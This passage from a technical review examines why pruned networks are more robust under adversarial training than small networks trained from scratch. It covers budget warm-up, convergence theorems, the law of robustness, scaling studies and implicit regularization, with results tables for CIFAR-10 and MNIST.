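Whether a network trains successfully can also depend on the training objective. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD adversarial training failed to converge with a perturbation budget of 64/255, eight times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. With the same budget, TRADES, a variant that minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack, reached about 50% training accuracy. A network that fails under one form of adversarial training may therefore learn under another.

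### Raising the budget gradually

If a large budget traps the network at the start, training could begin with a small budget. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues tested this with a warm-up that raises the budget from zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve. In the linear version for MNIST, the budget reaches its target of 0.4 after 50 of the 100 epochs and stays there.

At the beginning, giving the same answer for every image has no advantage, so the network learns to classify clean images. The attack then grows stronger in small steps, and at each step the network already has features that training can adapt. Pruning helps in a similar way, because the small network starts with weights already trained to classify attacked images.

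LeNets at width factors 2 and 4 failed to converge on MNIST with a constant budget of 0.4. With either warm-up, they trained successfully and reached what Liu, Salzmann and colleagues call competitive results. This test was harder than the one by Ye and colleagues, who used a budget of 0.3, at which the LeNet at width factor 4 trained without a warm-up. Gradually raising the learning rate instead of the budget worked less well, and some runs still failed.

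Liu, Salzmann and colleagues conclude that small networks often have robust solutions that training with a constant budget misses, and they cite pruned networks as examples. Their experiment also shows that a small network can reach such a solution without a large one. However, the networks they name as successes have width factors 2 and 4, so the result does not directly cover width factor 1, where the layers are narrowest and most likely to die. Pruning is still the best-documented way to make a network of width factor 1 robust.

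### What the convergence proofs cover

Ye and colleagues based their explanation on theory showing that, in ordinary training, networks with far more parameters than necessary can reach a very low loss. Two groups have since proved similar results for adversarial training.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, consider a network with H layers, each m neurons wide, and an input of dimension d. They keep the weights within a small distance of their random starting values, with R controlling the distance. They then show that training comes within τ of the lowest worst-case loss available in that region, provided that, up to constant factors,

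$$m \ge \max\left(\frac{R^9 H^{16}}{\tau^7},\; d^2\right)$$

The training loss is measured against the attack used in training, so the guarantee against PGD may not hold against a stronger attack.

The proof works because a very wide network can change its outputs a lot while each weight hardly moves. Over such small distances the network is almost linear in its weights, which makes the loss nearly convex. Although the attacker changes the loss at every step, a standard result from online learning guarantees that the average loss during training will be close to that of the best fixed weights in the region.

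The guarantee is of little use unless these fixed weights are also robust. For one type of two-layer network, Gao and colleagues' proof that robust weights exist nearby requires the width to grow exponentially with the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to polynomial growth for two-layer ReLU networks, assuming that the training images are well separated. If the closest two images are a distance δ apart and the attacker can move each by ρ, the separation γ can be at most δ(δ − 2ρ). The required width depends on (n/τ)^(1/γ), where n is the number of images.

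The widths are still far larger than those of any network in the pruning experiments. The fully connected layer of the LeNet at width factor 16 has 1,024 units. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the d² term alone is about 615,000 neurons per layer, ignoring constants. With two layers, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the other term is about 650 billion. The polynomial bound also becomes very large if some images are close together. With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, γ is at most 0.2, so the bound contains the fifth power of n/τ.

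These theorems support the first half of the pruning route, since they show that sufficient width makes adversarial training succeed. They do not show that narrow networks must fail, or that a wide network stays robust after pruning. They also concern the loss on training images, and Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity seems to help much less on new images. (They prove separately that fitting data robustly can require a larger network, which is a question of capacity rather than training.)

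### The gap where both networks train successfully

The largest gains from pruning arose because the scratch networks failed to learn at all, but most scratch networks in the experiments did learn. The best pruned networks of Ye and colleagues still beat those by 0.72 to 3.61 points of robust accuracy. A dead layer cannot explain this gap, because it would have made the scratch network predict the same class for every input.

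The existence argument still applies in a weaker form. On CIFAR-10, the LeNet at width factor 2 reached 55.03/33.29 from scratch and 62.10/35.55 after pruning. If that difference is more than chance, the shape can hold a better classifier than the one that scratch training found. The four pruned ResNets at width factor 1 were also within 0.23 points of each other in robust accuracy, although they came from starting networks of four different sizes. They may all have been close to the limit for that shape, while the scratch network stopped more than three points short. (The pruned ResNets may have been slightly larger, however.)

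Warm-up is a more direct test. If the pull towards a constant answer also holds back networks that learn, a gradual start should improve them. The next table shows results from Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, converted from error rates to accuracy. The budget is 0.4 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under the PGD attack used in training.

| Network and dataset | Width factor | Constant budget | Cosine warm-up | Linear warm-up |
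|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 16 | 98.44/91.42 | 98.92/93.36 | 98.94/93.31 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 71.75/43.78 | 74.94/43.94 | 76.44/43.91 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.38/45.00 | 81.57/46.05 | 81.45/46.54 |

On CIFAR-10, warm-up raised the VGG's clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points but barely changed its robustness. It raised the ResNet's robust accuracy by up to 1.5 points, several times the variation between runs, and barely changed its clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues gained only 0.72 points of robust accuracy by pruning a ResNet to the same width, so warm-up may help as much as pruning at this size. But their network trained from scratch had already reached 47.28%, more than either warm-up result. The two groups also trained their networks and chose which epoch to report differently, so warm-up might have added less to the stronger baseline.

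In a later experiment, as in the VGG one, warm-up mainly improved clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) describes two methods that adapt the perturbation budget to each training image. With both methods, starting with a budget of 4/255 for the first 80 epochs raised clean accuracy, by 2.5 and 2.9 points, but raised robust accuracy by less than half a point. Pruning also raised clean accuracy more than robust accuracy in several of the experiments by Ye and colleagues, including the one with the smallest ResNet. None of these warm-up experiments used a ResNet at width factor 1, where training from scratch succeeded but pruning gained the most.

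Starting weights might also matter more in adversarial training because it is harder to move between good solutions. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and searched for a curve between their weights along which the loss stayed low. They found such curves easily after ordinary training or adversarial training with a small budget. With a larger budget, the loss rose along the curve. A network that settles in a mediocre solution may therefore have no easy path to a better one. Pruning could place it near a better one from the start. This evidence is only indirect, since the experiment did not include pruned networks.

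Some results suggest that small dense networks are not always hard to train, at least with a suitable schedule. When Wang, Liao and colleagues removed 90% of the filters from VGG-16, a dense network of the same size trained from scratch was 1.2 points more robust than the pruned one.

Test accuracy alone cannot show whether training causes the smaller gap. If the network trained from scratch also has a higher adversarial loss on the training images than the pruned network, training has failed to find weights that fit those images as well. If the training losses are equal and only the test results differ, the pruned network generalizes better, and easier optimization does not explain the difference. Ye and colleagues report test accuracy for these networks but not the training losses needed to tell which is the case.

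## How large must the starting network be, and does the final size still set a limit?

If pruning works because large networks are easier to train, starting from a larger network should give a better small one. Ye and colleagues pruned networks of several starting widths to the same final widths, so their results can test this prediction.

### The effect of starting width

The table shows robust accuracy after ADMM filter pruning.

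| Network and dataset | Final width factor | From 2 | From 4 | From 8 | From 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 37.90 | 37.78 | 38.01 | 37.99 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | | 43.14 | 43.17 | 42.86 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | | | 45.49 | 47.19 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 31.33 | 32.41 | 31.91 | 31.30 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | | 34.52 | 35.42 | 35.55 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | | | 37.92 | 37.93 |
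| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35 | 89.41 | 92.16 | 87.79 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | | 91.77 | 93.93 | 89.95 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | | | 94.27 | 94.77 |

For the smallest ResNet, starting with a network twice as wide was enough to get the full benefit of pruning. The starting network at width factor 16 has about 64 times as many weights as the one at width factor 2 and was 6.9 points more robust before pruning, but their robustness differed by at most 0.1 points after pruning. Starting size also made little difference at a final width factor of 2. At a final width factor of 4, starting from 16 instead of 8 added 1.7 points. The training run at width factor 8 may have been unlucky, since the network's clean accuracy before pruning (77.26%) was slightly lower than that of a network half as wide (77.35%).

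On MNIST, the largest starting network gave clearly worse results at the two smallest final sizes. A network pruned from width factor 8 to 1 reached 92.16% accuracy, while one pruned from 16 to 1 reached 87.79%. At a final width factor of 2, accuracy was 93.93% starting from 8 and 89.95% starting from 16. With 10,000 test images, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 0.3 points, so the choice of test images cannot explain gaps of about four points. Variation between training runs might explain them, because each figure comes from a single network.

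A network at width factor 16 can copy any network at width factor 8 by setting its extra filters to zero, so the best small network inside it must be at least as good as the best one inside the network at 8. The pruning method failed to find it. To get from 16 to 1, the method has to reduce the first layer from 32 filters to 2, and Ye and colleagues list only one setting for the number of ADMM rounds and the strength of the penalty. More rounds, or pruning in stages, might have removed the disadvantage. Starting from a larger ResNet also hurt their simpler method, which prunes once and then retrains: at width factor 1, the network pruned from 16 was 1.9 points less robust than the one pruned from 2.

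In every row of the table, the best starting network was four or eight times as wide as the final one. Many of the differences are too small to make this a rule, and the experiments didn't include starting widths above 16. But the results do show that more capacity during training isn't always better. The starting network has to be wide enough to train successfully, which the MNIST network at width factor 2 was not. Beyond that, extra width brings little benefit and can make pruning harder. It also increases computation, and one pass through the ResNet at width factor 16 takes about 64 times as much arithmetic as a pass at width factor 2.

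Starting widths of 2 and 16 give the same result in the first row, which could also be explained by the extra training rather than the width. A network with a starting width of 1 might do nearly as well with the same second stage of training, but the experiments don't include that control. Extra training alone is a less likely explanation on MNIST, where the small networks had not learned anything to build on.

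### Accuracy at smaller final sizes

Beyond a certain point, making the starting network larger makes little difference, but the final size matters throughout. For each width, the next table shows the most robust ResNet that Ye and colleagues obtained by pruning and the clean accuracy of a network of that width after ordinary training from scratch.

| Final width factor | Approximate share of weights | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, best pruned network |
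|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (unpruned) | all | 94.80 | 82.71/49.31 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 93.11 | 81.83/48.00 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 91.93 | 78.85/47.19 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 87.05 | 73.36/43.17 |
| 1 | 1/256 | 84.23 | 64.52/38.01 |

Robust accuracy falls by 2.1 points with the first sixteenfold reduction in weights and by 9.2 points with the second. Clean accuracy falls by 18.2 points from the largest network to the smallest with adversarial training, and by 10.6 points with ordinary training. A small robust network made by pruning therefore still performs worse than a large one, even when it beats a small network trained from scratch.

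HYDRA reports the same pattern for unstructured pruning. The sparse networks that Sehwag and colleagues trained from scratch lost more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. Even with a weaker attacker (a budget of 2/255), the small network with 75% of its weights missing kept only 79% of its robust accuracy but 92% of its clean accuracy. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly as they became sparser, but still faster than they lost clean accuracy.

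Those networks were all trained from scratch, so part of the loss could come from difficulty in training. Pruned networks are a better test of the effect of size. The next table is calculated from HYDRA's accuracies on CIFAR-10 with ordinary and adversarial training.

| Pruned network | Weights removed | Fraction of clean accuracy kept, ordinary training | Fraction of robust accuracy kept, adversarial training |
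|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Expressing the losses as fractions exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because robust accuracy starts from a lower level. But the gap also appears in percentage points. Removing 99% of VGG-16's weights lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points with ordinary training and robust accuracy by 10.2 points with adversarial training.

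A better architecture can make up for having fewer weights in the final network. At 99% pruning, WideResNet-28-4 reaches 47.3% robust accuracy with about 61,000 weights, while VGG-16 reaches 41.7% with about 153,000.

Sehwag and colleagues also report that pruning 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points in WideResNet-28-10, compared with 1.4 points in the narrower WideResNet-28-4 (2.0 when calculated from their results table). But by the width rule, the pruned wider network still has about 3.8 million weights, while the pruned narrower one has 0.6 million, so the comparison does not show that a wider starting network gives a better small one.

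### How many weights a robust classifier needs

Theory offers one reason why small networks lose robustness. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved lower bounds on the size of robust ReLU networks. They define size as the number of non-zero connections, so the bounds apply to pruned networks as well as small dense ones.

Suppose there are N training images with d values each, and images from different classes are always well separated. A network that classifies all the training images robustly needs at least about √(Nd) weights, and roughly Nd weights are enough. For MNIST, √(Nd) is about 6,900, ignoring constants. The smallest LeNet has a little over 13,000 weights, so the lower bound does not rule out that it could classify all the training images robustly.

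New images are a different matter. Li, Jin and colleagues show that in some cases the necessary size grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. Their construction works as follows:

1. Take a grid of points on a flat surface, with neighbouring points at least 2r apart.
2. Move each point a tiny distance above or below the surface, choosing the direction arbitrarily. Points above belong to one class and points below to the other.
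3. An ordinary classifier only needs to check which side of the surface a point is on.
4. An attacker can push every point back onto the surface, so a robust classifier has to recognize each point by its position on the grid. In effect, it must memorize an arbitrary pattern of labels.

With r = 0.1 and d = 10, the grid has 5⁹ points, or almost two million. A network with few weights can produce only a limited number of label patterns, so some patterns require a very large network.

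The result may restrict real images less than it seems to, because it proves only that difficult datasets exist, and photographs or handwritten digits may be much easier. The minimum size in the theorem is also far smaller than the number of grid points. Ignoring constants, it grows as (2r)^(−(d−1)/6), which gives about 11 weights for d = 10 but about 10⁹¹ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the images vary in only k ways, the exponent depends on k instead of d, and Li, Jin and colleagues cite work that reduces MNIST images to about ten numbers. The theorem also rules out only error below some constant, which is 10% in their proof sketch. Robust CIFAR-10 networks in the pruning experiments misclassify about half of the attacked images, so their error is far above that level.

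### The law of robustness

A second result describes how robustness should change with size. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. When this constant is small, slight changes to an image cannot alter the output much.

Take a function with p parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

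$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, the part that can't be predicted from the inputs. The average squared error on the training data must be below σ² by at least η. About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit takes about nd.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. Its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With M candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most M times as large. A network with p weights behaves roughly like a family of M functions with log M ≈ p. For at least one to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

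The law rests on several assumptions:

- The weights are not enormous, and a small change in the weights changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant, or are a mixture of groups that do.
- The labels contain some noise, and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise level. A network that stops training earlier can escape the bound.

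Suppose pruning cuts VGG-16 from 15.3 million weights to 153,000. The data are the same, so n and d do not change, and the minimum Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of √100 = 10. The network itself need not become ten times less smooth, because its Lipschitz constant may have been well above the minimum before pruning.

Pruning does not avoid this limit, because the law applies to every function of a given size, however it was found. A small dense network has the same lower bound whether its weights come from a large network or from random starting values. For unstructured pruning, Bubeck and Sellke prove a separate version in which the number of non-zero weights, s, replaces p. The size of the original network enters this version only through a logarithm, which accounts for the choice of which weights to keep. With their estimate for a 16-layer network, this choice changes the factor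 of 10 in the VGG-16 example to about 9.7. They also note that distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, cannot avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

This is compatible with pruned networks beating networks of the same size trained from scratch. Both have the same minimum, and pruning may get closer to it.

### How far the law applies to real networks

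Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters, assuming that MNIST images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150. By similar reasoning, they estimated that a good robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters.

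A pruning result weakens the MNIST comparison. The jump at 200,000 parameters is where training from scratch began to work, but a pruned LeNet reached 92.16% robust accuracy with about 13,000 weights, roughly one fifteenth of the size at the jump and less than one seventieth of the law's lowest estimate.

The pruned LeNet doesn't contradict the law, however. It misclassified 2.7% of clean test images, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the noise level on MNIST as an error of a couple of per cent, so the network may not fit the data closely enough for the law to apply. A network can also resist perturbations up to a fixed size without having a small Lipschitz constant, because its function can be steep in places that no allowed attack reaches. The law also uses Euclidean distance, while the experiments limit the change to each pixel separately.

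The LeNet's small size is another problem. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), isoperimetry gives a stronger bound than a standard argument only for functions with a Lipschitz constant below √(d/c), where c describes how strongly the inputs satisfy the assumption. Ignoring constants, the smallest Lipschitz constant the law allows is below that level only if the network has more weights than there are training images. VGG-16 with 153,000 weights meets this condition on the 50,000 standard CIFAR-10 training images, but the LeNet has fewer weights than the 60,000 images in MNIST.

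*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and gives a bound of order √(n/p). This bound doesn't depend on the dimension d, but removing 99% of the parameters still raises the minimum tenfold. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to functions with several outputs, among other cases, and restates the original version with explicit constants. These include a division by 512, which makes the guaranteed minimum very small. With all 784 pixels, c = 1 and the largest possible η, the minimum on MNIST would exceed 1 only for networks with fewer than about 180 parameters. The law therefore helps explain how robustness might scale with size, but engineers can't use it to work out how many weights a particular network needs.

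### The best size for a training budget

Scaling studies measure the effect of size directly, by training many networks and fitting a formula to the results. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that larger models do not bring proportionate gains in robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then worked out how to divide a training budget between network size and data. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For perfect synthetic data, one of their formulas for the loss is

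$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More data reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. In this formula, then, each network size has a minimum loss that no amount of training data can remove.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the network's size and D is the number of training images. On the same compute budget, a larger network therefore trains on fewer images. By this formula, the best N grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the best D as the budget to the power 0.52. With a hundred times the budget, the best network is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images.

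A network can therefore be too large for the computation available to train it. The previous record on CIFAR-10 was 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, from a network with 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million weights and the same training computation. They also estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. Since each image takes half as much computation to process, this means training on about 2.2 times as many images. For a modest reduction in size, training a smaller network for longer may take less computation than training a large one and pruning it.

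That estimate doesn't extend to the smallest pruned networks. If the network keeps shrinking, the first term alone eventually exceeds the target loss, and no amount of data can compensate. The smallest network Bartoldson and colleagues studied had 6 million weights, while the ResNet at width factor 1 has fewer than 100,000. They also had far more training images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and they did not test pruning.

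According to their formulas, accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited size. This is partly because the attack can make an image's original class unrecognizable or make it look like another class. Of the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified, they judged 727 to be invalid for this reason.

Later studies also find benefits from size, but they are less relevant to pruning. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but its attacks include random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than a search for the worst perturbation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied text classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models, and measured how much adversarial training they needed before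 an attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples, but each round of training took more compute. When trained against a weaker attack, no classifier of any size reached the target.

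## Does pruning help because it regularizes?

A regularizer is anything in training that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely, which usually makes it more accurate on new ones. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Regularization is implicit when the loss contains no such penalty but the training procedure still favours simpler solutions. The hypothesis is that pruning regularizes implicitly, so that a network trained large and then cut down ends up with smaller weights, or with outputs that change more gradually with the input, than a network of the same final size trained directly.

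Small size can also regularize a network, but that cannot explain a gap between two networks of equal size. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studied networks pruned before training, without an attacker. Up to a certain pruning fraction, the training loss still goes to zero and the guarantee for performance on new data improves as more weights are removed. At some larger fraction, the network can still memorize its training data but does no better than guessing on new data. The benefit doesn't require a trained large network, so a sparse network trained from scratch would get it too. Implicit regularization can explain pruning's lead only if training the large network first adds a further regularizing effect.

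### The argument from small weights

Wang, Liao and colleagues argue that pruned robust networks do well because their weights are closer to zero. They start from a known guarantee. Let g_k(x) be the network's score for class k and ŷ the class with the highest score. An attacker cannot change the prediction with a perturbation δ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min_{k \ne \hat{y}} \frac{g_{\hat{y}}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_{q,x}^{k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

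The numerator is the margin, the lead of the predicted class over class k. The denominator is the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast that lead can change near x. If the margin is 2 and the constant is 50, no perturbation smaller than 0.04 can change the prediction to class k. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a budget of about 10/255.

The second step limits the Lipschitz constant by the size of the weights, for q = 1 or 2:

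$$L_{q,x}^{k} \;\le\; \|v_{\hat{y}} - v_k\|_q \cdot \|W_1\|_p\, \|W_2\|_p \cdots \|W_{d-1}\|_p$$

Here d is the number of layers, W_j holds the weights of layer j, and v_k holds the last layer's weights for class k. Smaller weights lower the right-hand side, so the largest possible Lipschitz constant falls. Wang, Liao and colleagues conclude that a network with weights closer to zero may be more robust than another with the same structure.

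They also apply the formula to the number of non-zero weights by setting p = 0, but the theorem's conditions allow only p = 2 and p = ∞. A count of non-zero weights doesn't measure their size, so a function with a single weight of 1,000 has the same count as one with a single weight of 0.001 but is a million times as steep. Their sentence about this case also reverses the relationship by linking robustness to a higher proportion of non-zero weights. They probably meant zero weights, as they argue in the rest of the paper.

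An earlier theorem by Guo and colleagues gives better support for a link between sparsity and robustness. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) restates it as showing that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant, and that removing more weights lowers the bound further. But the theorem assumes that the remaining weights keep their values, whereas retraining changes them, and they may grow to make up for the missing ones.

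Even if pruning lowers the Lipschitz constant, it may not improve robustness, because the guarantee depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant. For example, halving all the weights in the last layer halves both the constant and the margin, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before.

The product of norms can also be far above the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the largest multipliers is 100, but the two layers together leave both inputs unchanged. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* calls this kind of bound overly pessimistic because it assumes that the most sensitive directions of all the layers line up.

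The looseness grows with depth. For p = 2, Guo and colleagues measure each layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that copies 512 inputs has a Frobenius norm of about 22.6, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With fifteen such layers, the product is about 2 × 10²⁰ and the true constant is still 1. A lower product therefore does not prove that one network is smoother than another. (Loose bounds can still be informative. A tighter one in the 2025 study was about ten times too high but had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured loss of robustness in small MNIST networks.)

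### Testing the argument on pruned networks

Wang, Liao and colleagues estimated the smallest successful perturbation by finding the lowest PGD budget that fooled the network on each image and averaging the results. If pruning makes networks smoother, this average distortion should rise. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it was 3.471 before pruning and between 1.630 and 3.002 in all twelve pruned versions. For DenseNet, another image classifier, seven of the eight pruned versions had higher distortion than the unpruned network, yet all eight had lower robust accuracy. Distortion and robust accuracy therefore do not reliably rise and fall together.

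The paper's histograms compare the weights of networks that inherited trained values with the weights of networks that started from random values. With network slimming and the two unstructured methods, most networks with inherited weights had at least as many weights near zero as the randomly initialized networks. With plain filter pruning, the networks with inherited weights had fewer. This fits the theory quite well, because plain filter pruning was also the method for which inheriting weights gained little or nothing.

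Lottery tickets also had more weights near zero than networks pruned once at the same ratio. But at 90% pruning, their robust accuracy was less than one percentage point higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A simpler explanation for the histograms is weight decay, which was used to train all these networks and pulls weights towards zero at every update. A network that inherits its weights has been through two rounds of training, so weight decay has had longer to act on it. The near-zero weights could be a by-product of that extra training and do nothing for robustness.

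Wang, Liao and colleagues also tried the most direct test of their idea, adding a penalty that makes a large network's weights sparse, and report that it failed. If near-zero weights were enough to cause robustness, the penalty should have worked, although a badly chosen penalty strength could also explain the failure.

### Restarting a large network from a small one

Wang, Liao and colleagues then reversed the usual direction of pruning, in a procedure they call inverse weights inheritance:

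1. Find a lottery ticket in a large network, using three or four single epochs of adversarial training.
2. Train the ticket adversarially for 120 epochs.
3. Copy its weights back into the large network and give all the other weights their original random values.
4. Train the large network adversarially, for either 45 epochs or until it converges.

The baseline was the same large network trained from random weights for 240 epochs or until convergence, whichever gave the better result. The table shows clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

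| Network | Baseline | Weights missing from the ticket | 45 more epochs | Until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.84/49.40 | 80% | 83.14/49.59 | 84.05/50.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.84/49.40 | 90% | 81.68/49.03 | 83.56/49.89 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.84/49.40 | 95% | 83.19/48.93 | 84.60/49.34 |
| VGG-16 | 78.57/44.68 | 80% | 81.15/47.46 | 81.21/47.38 |
| VGG-16 | 78.57/44.68 | 90% | 80.74/47.53 | 81.36/47.54 |
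| VGG-16 | 78.57/44.68 | 95% | 80.68/47.59 | 81.29/46.98 |

VGG-16 gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points of robust accuracy in all six runs, and clean accuracy rose as well. ResNet-18 gained at most 0.9 points and lost slightly in three runs. On CIFAR-100, both networks stayed within a point of the baseline.

The VGG-16 result shows that starting weights can affect the final robustness of a network that trains successfully. Network size cannot explain the result, since the final network is as large as the baseline. Longer training cannot explain it either, because the 45-epoch version used fewer than 170 epochs in total. The quality of the ticket hardly mattered, because although the 95% ticket was about five points less robust than the others by itself, the large network restarted from it did as well as those restarted from the other tickets.

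The histograms again show more weights near zero in the restarted networks, and Wang, Liao and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But if smoother outputs had caused the gain, the distortion figure for VGG-16 should have risen above the baseline's 3.471. It was lower in all six runs, ranging from 1.600 to 3.341.

Easier optimization explains the result at least as well. The large network started with some weights already trained against attacks, and it probably also got a second cycle of high and low learning rates. A useful control would restart the baseline in the same way from a random 5% of its own trained weights. Without that control, the experiment shows that a good start helps but not why. The experiment also did not start with a trained large network, so it doesn't particularly support the claim that large networks find simpler solutions.

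### Whether compression creates sensitive directions

Robustness depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on their total size, which is the focus of the argument from small weights. The 2025 compressibility study examined this arrangement in detail. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the stretch factors are called singular values. A layer with four singular values of 2 has a Frobenius norm of 4, the square root of the sum of their squares. A layer with singular values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same norm, but an attacker who pushes the input in its one strong direction can change the output twice as much with a push of the same size.

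The second layer is easy to compress because its effect lies entirely in one direction. The study calls such layers compressible and predicts that they will be more vulnerable. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately, the corresponding danger is a few neurons or filters with much larger weights than the rest.

Sparsity inside a neuron has the opposite effect. A neuron with four weights of 1 and a neuron with a single weight of 2 have the same sum of squares. If every input can change by ε, the first neuron's output can change by 4ε and the second's by only 2ε. In the experiments, a penalty that pushed individual weights towards zero offset some of the damage from concentrating weights in a few neurons. By this reasoning, unstructured pruning might regularize a network against per-pixel attacks even where structured pruning harms it.

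Most of the experiments compared full-size networks trained with different amounts of pressure to become compressible. The pressure came from a group penalty, which pushes whole neurons or filters towards zero, or from limits on the rank of each layer. The next table shows clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, for two pretrained transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers fine-tuned both with the group penalty.

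| Strength of the penalty | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Swin transformer, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0/38.3 | 88.9/38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6/36.2 | 87.7/36.0 |
| 0.01 | 89.3/21.9 | 88.0/32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3/12.3 | 88.1/15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9/11.1 | 87.5/8.3 |

The Swin transformer lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so a general loss of quality cannot explain the drop. Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 raised robustness overall, but robustness still fell by about the same proportion. Some convolutional networks became slightly more robust under a very weak penalty before the decline began.

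Attacks did use the strong directions. The researchers compared two small networks on 100 images. Attacks on the ordinary network spread over all 20 leading directions, while attacks on the compressible one concentrated on a few. On one image, PGD settled on the strongest direction within six steps, and an attack with access only to the network's output scores reached it after about 200.

Compressible networks also became vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many images. Increasing the overall size of the weights made networks less robust to ordinary attacks but did not make them vulnerable to universal adversarial examples.

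The study also pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one with the group penalty and one without. The penalized network degraded much less as the pruning ratio rose, but it did not match the unpruned network without the penalty at any ratio. The researchers then limited how much the norms of the strongest filters could differ and used a pruning rule that adapts to each layer. Together, these changes preserved more of both clean and robust accuracy.

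The best evidence for implicit regularization comes from a study of two existing pruning methods. HARP and grouped kernel pruning, which removes parts of filters in groups, both left ResNet-18 with smaller operator norms than simpler pruning did. (An operator norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input.) Neither method explicitly aims for this, and grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training. Good pruning methods may therefore keep a network from becoming too sensitive to changes in its input. But the study compares pruning methods with each other and trains no small dense network from scratch. Measuring operator norms in such a network and in a pruned one of the same shape would test the claim directly.

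Feng and colleagues describe a related danger in unstructured pruning, which can raise a layer's condition number (its largest singular value divided by its smallest). If these values are 4 and 0.5, the condition number is 8, and a 1% change in the input can change the output by up to 8%. Heavy pruning can leave a row or column of weights all zeros, which makes the condition number infinite. Feng and colleagues argue that at extreme sparsity this harm outweighs the benefit of a lower Lipschitz limit, so pruning improves robustness only when it is moderate. They report that penalizing the condition number improves robustness at high pruning ratios.

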